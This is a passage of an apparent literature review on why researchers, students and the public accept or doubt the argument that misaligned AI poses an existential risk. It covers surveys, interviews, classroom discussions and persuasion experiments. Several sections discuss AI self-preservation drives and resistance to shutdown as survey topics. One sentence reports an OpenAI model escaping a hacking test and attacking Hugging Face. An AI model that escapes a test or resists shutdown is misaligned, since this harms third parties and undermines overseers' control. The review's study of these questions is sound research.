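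Grace's survey also asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or something similar was again 5%. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. It is therefore unlikely that a few very worried respondents produced the headline result. The comparison also bears on the knowledge-deficit explanation, because it suggests that unfamiliarity with the subject does not, by itself, lead researchers to call the risk negligible.

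The size of the number deserves less trust. AI Impacts concedes that experts' predictions often shift with the wording of the question and that some respondents may have been imagining disasters other than literal extinction. It also discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which one group's estimates of the probability of extinction fell by a factor of nearly a million after they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that this applies to her survey, because a person who meant one in a million would more naturally have entered 0% or 1% than 5%. That is plausible, but the Karger result is still a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement.

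O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking experts for forecasts at all, because it treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for its own. The UCL team reports 7.6% because it counts everyone who started the survey, whereas the 4,260 responses it analysed are about 4% of the 99,516 invitations. Both surveys' response rates are low enough that the people who replied may differ from those who didn't.

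### Newer evidence about researchers

Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts ran another edition in 2024, but in late 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the AI Impacts question and used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

More recent studies suggest greater concern, although none used the same question with a comparable sample. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. However, an outcome could count as catastrophic while being much less severe than extinction, such as a financial loss of more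 than $100 billion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that AI capabilities would grow explosively.

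In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signatories choose themselves, so their signatures are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. In a newer survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A researcher could want that because of misuse, job losses or misalignment, so the result doesn't show which premises of the misalignment arguments researchers accept.

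### Field's nine statements

Field's survey of 111 AI experts covers respondents' reasons in more detail. Field turned the most common objections from 42 of Vael Gates's interviews into nine statements, then emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. About a tenth replied. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

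Participants rated each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The last three columns show average ratings.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
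| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
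| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The column for safety researchers calls for caution because it covers so few people. Field gives their share as 9.3%, which would be about ten people out of 111. Seven people could also have produced every average in the column, so the true number may be even smaller.

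77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who gives catastrophe a 2% chance could reasonably hold both views, since 2% may be enough to warrant concern but is far below the 50% that some people estimate. Agreeing that the risks are overstated is therefore weak evidence that a person rejects the misalignment argument.

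Academics and safety researchers were surprisingly close on whether machines will try to preserve themselves, averaging 3.35 and 3.71 respectively. They were much further apart on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (2.93 against 1.29). So among these experts, the disagreement seems to be less about premise 3 than about premise 4, the claim that people will fail to notice and correct the fault in time. The two groups also differed widely over whether AGI is too distant to worry about.

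Field finds two outlooks. In the first, AI is a "controllable tool". People who thought future AIs would have no goals also tended to think that humans could turn them off and that the risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the second, AI is an "uncontrollable agent". People who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives also tended to think that researchers should take catastrophe seriously. Each outlook is a set of statements that people tended to answer in the same way. Such correlations can appear even when people are spread evenly between two extremes, so they do not show that experts divide into two camps. Many average ratings were near 3, so a good number of respondents probably sat somewhere in the middle.

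The "tool" outlook sounds like what the Virginia Tech students said, but Field's statement is a stronger claim because it is about what future AIs will be, while the students were describing software they used for homework.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubts?

Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises. The survey supports this knowledge-deficit explanation less well than it first appears to.

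In Field's survey, 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the idea, and probably more, since the 63% includes people who recognised the name. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, which is too low. Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with technical terms from outside AI safety. For example, about 43% had never heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning, or had only heard of it.

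Since 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, at least 14% of the sample must have held this view without being familiar with the term "instrumental convergence". Perhaps they had worked the idea out for themselves or seen it in films.

People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Safety researchers could account for much of this correlation. They knew the term from their work, and they averaged 1.57 on the "overstated" question, compared with 3.27 for academics. A few people with such different answers can create a weak correlation in a sample of 111. The paper gives no correlation that excludes them.

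A rough calculation suggests that safety researchers may account for part of another of Field's results. Of the experts familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. About 26 people were familiar with the concept, so the 15% is only four people. Suppose that all seven to ten safety researchers were in this group. Their average of 1.29 implies that none of them agreed, so excluding them would leave four who agreed out of 16 to 19 people, or 21–25%. That is still below 41%, but with such small numbers the gap could be due to chance.

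Even a strong correlation would not show whether the familiarity or the concern came first. Field's survey included a small experiment that could have helped to settle this. Participants rated the nine statements, read a short passage and then rated the statements again. Field assigned the passages at random:

- an extract by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of aligning AI with human aims
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals mainly with other technologies
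- part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future
- a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it did not mention AGI or existential risk

After reading, people were slightly more concerned on average, but no passage had a statistically significant effect. Participants found Russell's extract the most convincing.

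If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, an introduction to the argument should have changed opinions at least slightly. Field suggests that the experts held firm worldviews and may have been defensive. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each passage, which is too few to reliably distinguish a modest but useful change of opinion from chance. The reading also took less than five minutes, and Joy's essay could have taught readers little about misaligned AI. The result is some evidence that a single page will not convert a sceptical expert, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a course or a long conversation.

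Some participants' comments suggest that they wanted better evidence for the forecast, not that they were stuck on an unfamiliar concept. Asked what they found implausible in the passage, one expert wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extending a line on a graph, pointing out that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, would eventually require transistors smaller than physics allows.

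## Interviews and classroom discussions

Two sets of long conversations show people's reasons more fully than ratings can. In 2022, most of the machine-learning researchers who resisted the misalignment argument expected engineers to fix the problem. In 2026, most of a group of politics students saw no problem, because they thought an AI could not want anything. Neither group consists of beginners in computing, but many of the researchers, and probably most of the students, were new to the argument.

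### Gates's interviews with researchers

Gates held the 97 interviews in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Most were academics, and 38 were PhD students. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, so people worried about those risks had no special reason to accept.

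Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI, then whether and when AI would have the mental abilities to replace all current human jobs, and then introduced the CEO AI. Gates then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and that this is also dangerous. These are roughly premises 2 and 3, with a claim about danger added to each. When interviewees disagreed, Gates often argued back.

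Fifty-five researchers called the first argument valid at some point, 40 never did and two gave no answer. Fifty-eight also called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both, and at most 37 called it valid without ever calling it invalid. Some of those who said both presumably changed their minds as they talked. Others may have accepted only half of the claim, agreeing that systems will miss their designers' target but doubting that this is dangerous. The second argument had similar support, with 55 researchers calling it valid at some point and 36 never doing so.

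*Interviews* lists the common reasons for rejecting the first argument:

1. Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work.
2. Humans have alignment problems too.
3. People will test the systems and catch faults before release.
4. Designers will not choose an objective that causes the problem.
5. Alignment does not need to be perfect.

The first category groups quite different remarks, but like the third and fourth, it expresses trust in engineering. People who hold this view can accept that objectives go wrong in early versions, as they do in most software, and disagree only about whether the faults will remain uncorrected long enough to matter. The researchers responded similarly to the second argument, expecting designers to avoid training objectives that reward resisting shutdown and humans or other AI systems to keep watch.

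The objection that compares AI with humans is that people already live with others who do not share their goals, so misaligned AI may do no more damage than people do to each other. Gates answered that most individuals have little power, and that humans resemble each other in biology and upbringing, so an AI's goals could be much further from ours than one person's are from another's. That answer depends on premise 1, because it assumes machines with far more power than an ordinary person. The fifth objection, which resembles Thorstad's point about the system that slightly overvalues green tea, applies to Gates's first argument because that argument uses the word "exactly".

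Seventeen researchers said that misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were going on, which may have made nuclear war seem the more pressing danger.

Doubts about premise 1 also mattered a great deal in 2022. Three-quarters of the researchers said at some point that AGI would eventually arrive, but only 32% of those put it within 50 years, while 40% said 50 to 200 years. Of the whole sample, 22% thought it would never happen, most often because they could not see AI's progress at the time leading to it. Gates concludes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that expecting AGI was close to a prerequisite for worrying about it. "Never" was not always a firm answer, since nine of the thirty people who gave it at some point also estimated when AGI might arrive.

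This part of the interviews is now the most dated. The leading researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 largely agreed that AI agents would gradually turn from "assistants" or "tools" into "autonomous AI developers", but disagreed about what would happen after that. They were more eminent than Gates's random sample, so some of the difference between the two sets of answers comes from who was interviewed.

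### Familiarity and lasting effects

About 76% of Gates's researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Of the 55 who called the first argument valid, 30 had never heard of alignment. About 53% of those unfamiliar with the term called the argument valid, compared with about 63% of those who knew it, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Gates describes the link between familiarity and sympathy as weak "but fairly robust" across the measures. These results give the knowledge-deficit explanation mixed support. Many people accepted the argument within minutes of hearing it, which suggests that some had lacked only an introduction, but more than a third of those who already knew the term still did not call the argument valid.

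A researcher's daily work may matter as much as vocabulary. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports more sympathy for misalignment arguments among researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, than among those in computer vision. In the reinforcement learning group, 30% never called the first argument valid, compared with 57% in computer vision, although each field had only about 20 people. People who train systems on rewards have more chances to see one earn its reward in a way nobody wanted. Gates describes the comparisons between fields as "chaotic" and does not trust most of them, so this difference is only a lead worth following.

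Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates did not ask in which direction their beliefs had moved, so the replies do not show how many had been persuaded. Among those who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of everyone else (calculated by subtraction). An unconvinced researcher might have been persuaded later, or might have found the subject more interesting than expected.

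The follow-up still looks more promising than Field's experiment, in which researchers read a short passage and barely changed their ratings. A person who talks for an hour can raise an objection and get an answer, unlike someone reading a page of text. But Gates had no comparison group, and the researchers reported their own beliefs to the person who had interviewed them.

The interviewer may have contributed to the interviews' effect. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open someone is to change, and thinks that being friendly, familiar with AI and a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford helped. Gates also suspects that established researchers need more dialogue than younger people do, because they must fit a new idea into a developed picture of their field. According to Field, Gates found that machine-learning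 researchers preferred technical material by their colleagues to philosophical material.

The interviews have two large weaknesses. First, Gates sometimes chose to skip questions. For example, Gates tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if they seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have done so. Of the 58 people with an answer to that question, 24 said yes, but the share across all 97 was probably lower. Second, one person attached most of the labels to the transcripts, such as "valid" and "invalid", without blinding, and nobody checked them all. Borderline remarks could have been labelled either way, and there must have been many of them, since at least 18 people were on each side of the first argument.

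### Politics students in 2026

dvd, the pseudonym of an instructor at an urban public university in the United States, posted a long account on the forum LessWrong of how students there reasoned about AI in the spring and summer of 2026. The courses were on global politics, and few of the students had ever written code. They had, however, done readings on AI and its risks, heard lectures on both and nearly finished a project with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every student submitted written thoughts before class, and those who wanted to then joined the discussion. dvd also drew on a day-long workshop for a student organisation.

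The students agreed most clearly that AI does what people tell it to do. They reasoned that ChatGPT does nothing until somebody types a prompt, and that its output reflects that prompt. They thought the same of agents, since Claude Code builds software only when a person asks for it. In their view, a system that wants nothing has no reason to scheme or resist shutdown, and no goals for people to obstruct. When dvd suggested that an AI might act as if it had goals, whether or not it wanted anything, they rejected that for the same reason.

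They could imagine an AI causing a meltdown by mismanaging a nuclear power plant, but they denied that it would persist. Even if someone gave an agent an open-ended instruction, such as to make the world a better place, they expected it to work for a while, check in, and stop if a person told it to. They therefore rejected premise 3, and with it most of the reason to worry about premise 4. They also assumed that only a few governments and large companies would control highly capable AI, and that careful people would write its prompts.

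The class discussed the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys humanity to get more material. The students found it interesting but not credible. They said that anything clever enough to extract the iron from human blood would understand that nobody had asked for that. dvd suspects that many of them, like many people generally, believe in objective standards of right and wrong that a sufficiently intelligent AI would discover and follow.

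These two beliefs are harder to reconcile than the students seem to have thought. A machine that does strictly what it is told would go on making paperclips, while one that works out what a person meant makes many decisions that the prompt does not contain. The students could reply that it makes those decisions only in the user's service, which may well be what they had in mind. But then they are relying on the system to have the right aim, and whether developers can reliably give it one is the question in premise 2.

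The students also dismissed the argument because they distrusted AI companies. They reasoned that nobody would build a machine they expected to kill everyone, so executives who warn of extinction cannot be sincere. Some suggested that talk of killer robots distracts from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres. Others thought the word "rogue" helps companies escape blame. On this view, a chatbot that contributes to a suicide is a defective product, and calling it rogue is like Ford selling a car with faulty brakes and then complaining about "rogue cars".

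A reader of the post asked how students could believe both in defective AI products and in AI that reliably understands what people want. dvd answered that the belief about defective products was a moral point about who is responsible. That seems right, and it means the car comparison does not count against the misalignment argument. A product that does harm its maker never intended is misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the students had accepted a mild form of premise 2 without calling it misalignment.

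When dvd asked students to suppose that the executives were sincere, several welcomed the idea. They expected AI to ruin their lives by taking their jobs, and thought the only thing likely to stop a technology executive was fear of dying too.

Many of the students were so pessimistic about jobs that they raised their hands to say they would personally starve because of AI's effect on the economy. They supported a pause, but mainly in deploying AI, so that people would have time to adjust their careers. They saw continued training in the meantime as a benefit because it would make the systems more reliable. If Quinnipiac had polled these students, many might have said they were very concerned about AI, and a reader could have mistaken that for belief in the misalignment argument.

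The students also saw little recent progress in AI. GPT-4, released in 2023, could already do most of what they wanted from a chatbot, and they expected new versions to be like new iPhones, heavily publicized but only slightly better. Claude Code did not change this impression, because they had never written software and didn't know how hard it was. They were just surprised that it was so easy. They were wrong about progress, and dvd told them so and had them try GPT-2, a model from 2019. They conceded that AI had improved since then. But learning the history of computer chess reinforced their original impression. Machines had beaten the best humans a decade before the students were born, and they asked why so little had happened since.

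dvd offers a plausible explanation, which is that the students had been asking more of chatbots as they grew up. A 19-year-old sets harder tasks than a 16-year-old, so a model that keeps pace with its user seems to stand still. Their other professors' constant warnings that AI was unreliable also played a part. Oddly, when dvd asked whether AI would be able to do a particular thing by a particular year, the students often made fairly bold predictions, and then denied that this would be fast.

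By the summer, nearly all of them also believed that AI was a financial bubble about to burst. When summer students heard how an OpenAI model had escaped a hacking test and attacked the company Hugging Face, they thought the model was doing the hacking it had been told to do.

All of this is one teacher's synthesis, and dvd says that students held a range of views on every point. Participation in the discussion was voluntary, and the courses treated AI as a matter of national security, which will have affected what students thought to say. But they were not simply repeating what their teacher wanted to hear, since they argued with their teacher, who also marked their exams, about the pace of progress. The knowledge-deficit explanation in its simple form does not fit these students well. Most still found the central idea unreal after meeting the main concepts, some of them in writing and again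 in lectures, and using an agent themselves.

### Other classrooms

Two people who replied to the post compared its list of views with their own experience. One had taught undergraduates about AI at another state university that year, with an emphasis on existential risk. The other had graduated in June 2026 and mostly knew computer science students who were already worried about AI.

| View in dvd's classes | The second instructor | The recent graduate |
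|---|---|---|
| AI has not improved quickly | Had not noticed this or its opposite | Had not seen it and found it surprising |
| AI will wreck our prospects | Most students were more negative than positive about AI | Common |
| Talk of catastrophe is a distraction | Did not remember many saying so | Common |
| AI has no desires | Fairly common | Had not seen it |
| AI is a bubble | Many thought so | Common |

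The second instructor found that the arguments for existential risk convinced some students, but many remained sceptical. Many also thought *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, sounded like science fiction. The belief that AI has no desires came up in both instructors' classes but not among the graduate's friends. Studying computer science might explain this difference, but so might the way the graduate chose the friends.

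Discussions with computing students are harder to find. *Reflection on a university discussion about the future and safety of AI* describes one at Charles University in Prague with about 20 people, two of them assistant professors and the rest students of AI and machine learning. The writer knew of one student who changed his mind and came to support the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models. One of the professors seemed to share a common criticism of longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, that they can justify anything by inventing probabilities and vast numbers of future people. That objection concerns how to reason about tiny chances of enormous harm, so it would not apply to someone who thinks the chance is 10%.

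An older exercise had a very different result. A teacher spent three sessions with each of two classes trying to get students to work out for themselves how AGI could kill everyone, and surveyed them before and after. *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness* reports that the students expected AGI to have a larger and worse impact afterward. People may well be more convinced by an argument they have built themselves. But the teacher had no control group, and one commenter pointed out that a competent professor who believes in almost any threat could make a class more worried about it.

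Some newcomers to computing may not have considered misalignment arguments enough to disagree with them. Another commenter on dvd's post described a brother who had just finished a software engineering degree in Britain. Before his job interviews, he had never heard of Claude Code and doubted that anyone would ask him about AI, but the entire interview was about it. He got a job and still used only the free version of ChatGPT. It is hard to picture premise 1 vividly when the only AI one knows is a chatbot that answers questions.

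### What beginners think a computer understands

Programming teachers have long dealt with a belief that sounds like the opposite of the students' view. In *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, Pea (1986) argued that beginners from primary school to college make the same three kinds of mistake in any programming language. They assume that several lines of a program can be active at once (parallelism), that the program has goals or knows what will happen elsewhere in it (intentionality), and that the code contains more of what they meant than they wrote (egocentrism). Pea traced all three to a "superbug", the assumption that a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language can interpret what the programmer wants.

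*Why Is programming an unnatural activity?* (Yamaplos, 2012) quotes a summary by Steve Thomas that gives an example of the first kind. A program checks whether a number called Size equals 10 and, if so, prints "Hello". A later line makes Size count upwards. The computer makes the check only once, before the count begins. Yet 8 of 15 high-school students in their second year of programming expected "Hello" to appear after the count reached 10, as if the check were still active.

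Beginners with the superbug expect a computer to grasp their intentions, much as dvd's students expected a highly capable AI to. A first programming course has to remove that expectation. Students learn, usually through many small, humbling mistakes, that the computer runs the code as written, regardless of what they intended.

Someone who has finally accepted the lesson that there is no mind in the machine, and that programs do only what people tell them to do, may find it absurd that a program could pursue a goal nobody gave it. This would help explain why people with some training in computing dismiss premise 3, but no study seems to have tested this hypothesis. The same lesson could also make premise 2 easier to accept, because every bug is a small case of a machine following its instructions and producing something nobody wanted.

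The closest evidence is a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, described in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), of how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Users with a computer science background, or with long experience of language models, treated it as an error and carried on. Novices saw the machine acting on its own, which they found uncanny and which made them more afraid of AI in general. Technical knowledge therefore seems to go with less alarm at strange behaviour. But the study groups programmers with heavy users of chatbots, so the cause could be familiarity. The programmers were also probably right that the nonsense was an error, and calling it one doesn't amount to rejecting the misalignment argument.

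Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Most of dvd's students had never programmed and were sure that AI only does what people tell it to do. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison survey, many American adults agreed with almost the same statement about generative AI. A programming course may strengthen the intuition, but people also acquire it without one.

AI assistants have also made the old lesson less true. *It's Weird that it Knows What I Want* (2023) takes its title from a beginner's comment about Copilot, a coding assistant. A student who said that about a compiler in 1986 would have had the superbug. The assistants of that period still needed clear requests. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Guha and colleagues, 2024) found that 120 beginners struggled to describe what they wanted to a code-writing model. Students who learn to program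 this way use a system that infers what they want, sometimes wrongly, which is closer to the situation in the misalignment argument than anything in Pea's classrooms.

Many students do not know where a chatbot's behaviour comes from. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) finds that they often only partly understand why chatbots state falsehoods, and judge answers by intuition instead of checking them systematically. A little practical work can improve their understanding. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) compares 162 students' explanations of odd chatbot output before and after the students trained a language model themselves. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model "searches the web", fell from 37 to 10, and more students attributed the faults to too little data or training.

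Someone who has seen a model's behaviour emerge from its training data has a reason to doubt that AI does only what people tell it to, because nobody wrote that behaviour as an instruction. The researchers were studying explanations of errors, so their results do not show whether the exercise changed anyone's view of the risks. A similar before-and-after study of a first programming course that asked students whether AI can do only what people tell it to would test the hypothesis directly.

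## Experiments that present the argument and measure belief

Polls and interviews record what people think of the misalignment argument, but only an experiment can show whether hearing it changes their minds. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on students in a first programming course. In experiments on other groups, a paragraph hardly changed opinions and a long essay changed them slightly. An hour with an advocate had a clearer effect, but that audience was already worried.

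### Short arguments

In 2024 AI Impacts, which also ran the large survey of AI researchers, tested brief arguments on the American public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again.

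AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments. "Competent non-aligned agents" is close to the misalignment argument: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them competent enough to gain power. Others have little to do with misalignment. "Catastrophic tools", for example, is the argument that AI will speed up the development of dangerous technologies and put them in more hands. AI Impacts added an eleventh text as a control. It had the same introduction as the others, which presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

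In the main round, 65% of people gave the same probability after reading, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate for the ten real arguments rose by about 1.3 percentage points, which is a small effect. The gap between the 20% and the 15% could plausibly be due to chance.

Of the eleven texts, the one about music ranked third from last at raising participants' estimates but was rated third most compelling. Participants may have been rating its case that AI will produce music, which was a good one. Even so, the ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changed anyone's view of the danger. One person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

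The arguments that raised estimates the most were about familiar human processes getting out of control. One was "catastrophic tools", and another was that people who gain great power through AI might choose a future that others would find catastrophic. Arguments about new kinds of agents, including the one closest to misalignment, raised estimates less. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans worry about humans using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing harm themselves. But with eleven texts and 500 people, each text had only about 45 readers. At the average rates, nine of them would have raised their estimates and seven would have lowered them, so a few people could change the whole ranking.

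### Counterarguments, sliders and expert estimates

In the poll's first round, by contrast, 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them, often after saying that the argument was fairly compelling. AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. One counterargument to "competent non-aligned agents" was that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which are not usually considered an existential risk. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

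The counterarguments probably caused the fall, although different people took part in each round, so the comparison was not randomised. A reader of the results called the reversal embarrassing for humans and suggested adding a reply to every counterargument. But the participants' reaction may have been reasonable. Many people already have a vague idea that AI could be dangerous, so a summary of the reasons may teach them little, while a good objection may be new to them.

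The way people entered their answers affected how often they changed them. Some typed a number, some dragged a slider and some pressed a button for a range, such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Some of those changes must have been accidental. Button users changed their answers about as often as people who typed, even though only a move to a different range registered as a change.

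People who answered with buttons also gave much lower estimates before reading any argument. Nathan Young, who helped to run the poll, suspects that offering "under 1%" and "1–5%" as options made small probabilities seem more acceptable. Estimates were high overall, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. If using buttons instead of a text box changes estimates this much, it is hard to conclude much from a rise of 1.3 points.

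The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although people who warn about AI in public often appeal to experts. The argument was that the median members of relevant expert groups often put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at, for example, 0.4% to 5%. One reader of the results suggested that because the average participant had just answered 24%, a figure of 5% gave them a reason to lower their estimate. The same figure might raise the estimate of someone who started at zero. The much-quoted 5% median from the survey of AI researchers could therefore reassure a large part of the public. The Center for AI Safety's statement avoids this problem because it includes no number. Other experiments have varied the messenger or the emotional tone, but AI Impacts did not.

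### Essays, with a check a month later

A much older experiment, reported in Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), used longer texts. Alexander asked about 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, about whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo.

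On a scale from 1 to 10, concern about AI risk rose by about half a point. The AI essays beat the placebo but did not differ significantly from each other. When Alexander surveyed readers again a month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a ten-point scale:

| Question (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
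| How likely is it to become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| How likely is it to do so within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| How likely is a superintelligent AI to turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| How likely is a hostile superintelligence to defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Before reading, people were more doubtful that human-level AI would arrive this century than that a superintelligent AI would turn on humanity, so premise 1 was the least convincing premise in 2016. The question about hostility comes closest to premises 2 and 3, though "hostile" suggests a hatred that neither premise requires.

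The sample does not represent newcomers well. Only about 2% of the readers had never heard of the debate. Roughly 1,000 had "a little familiarity" with it, and their concern rose by 0.8 points, which Alexander did not consider clearly different from the average. The readers also liked Alexander's writing. One commenter suspected that some had become more willing to agree because a favourite author was trying to convince them, and wondered whether the result would hold for "someone less beloved".

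The writer of a fixed text has to guess what readers think, and loses some of them when the guess is wrong. Another reader complained about an essay by Lyle Cantor, which told readers they were presumably thinking that an AI clever enough to take over the world would realise that paperclips were a stupid use of it. This reader had grown up on science fiction and thought no such thing, felt patronised, and stopped reading. Cantor explained that the passage was there because most people would have that objection. That was a reasonable guess, since dvd's politics students said something very similar ten years later.

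### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He summarised the case for expecting extinction in about 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better placed to interpret human values because they learn from human data.

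*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an anonymous survey that the audience answered before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both sets of answers for 89 of them. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

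People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| Heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One further person had heard nothing at all, and the totals imply that this person moved up too.

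The 60% in the top row is nine people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of all nine moving up would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the newcomers' shift, but the strength of the argument is not the only other one. Without a comparison group, Kestin and Soares could not tell whether the argument changed people's minds or whether an evening spent thinking about AI did. The audience had also just heard a speaker who plainly hoped they would be worried, and anonymity removes only some of the pressure to agree. Soares both gave the talk and helped measure its effect. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people the talk hadn't impressed were more likely to skip the second, the average rise is too high.

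Participants answered the familiarity question only after the event. Those who felt they had just learned a lot may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

Self-selection matters most for the question of why newcomers are unconvinced, because the newcomers at this talk arrived largely convinced. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. Starting estimates were not significantly related to familiarity, so respondents who had heard only a little must typically have arrived thinking that disaster was about as likely as not. People who find the idea absurd had little reason to attend a talk based on a book with that title. The sample also included only four undergraduates.

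Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* treats rising confidence as evidence that people had updated their beliefs. Confidence could equally have risen because people spent an hour on a hard question, mostly with someone who was sure of the answer.

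The audiences at the Harvard evening and in the first round of the AI Impacts poll both met counterarguments, but at Harvard the speaker could reply to them, and there the estimates rose. The replies may have contributed to the rise, but the two audiences had so little else in common that the comparison is only suggestive.

### Liking a text and being moved by it

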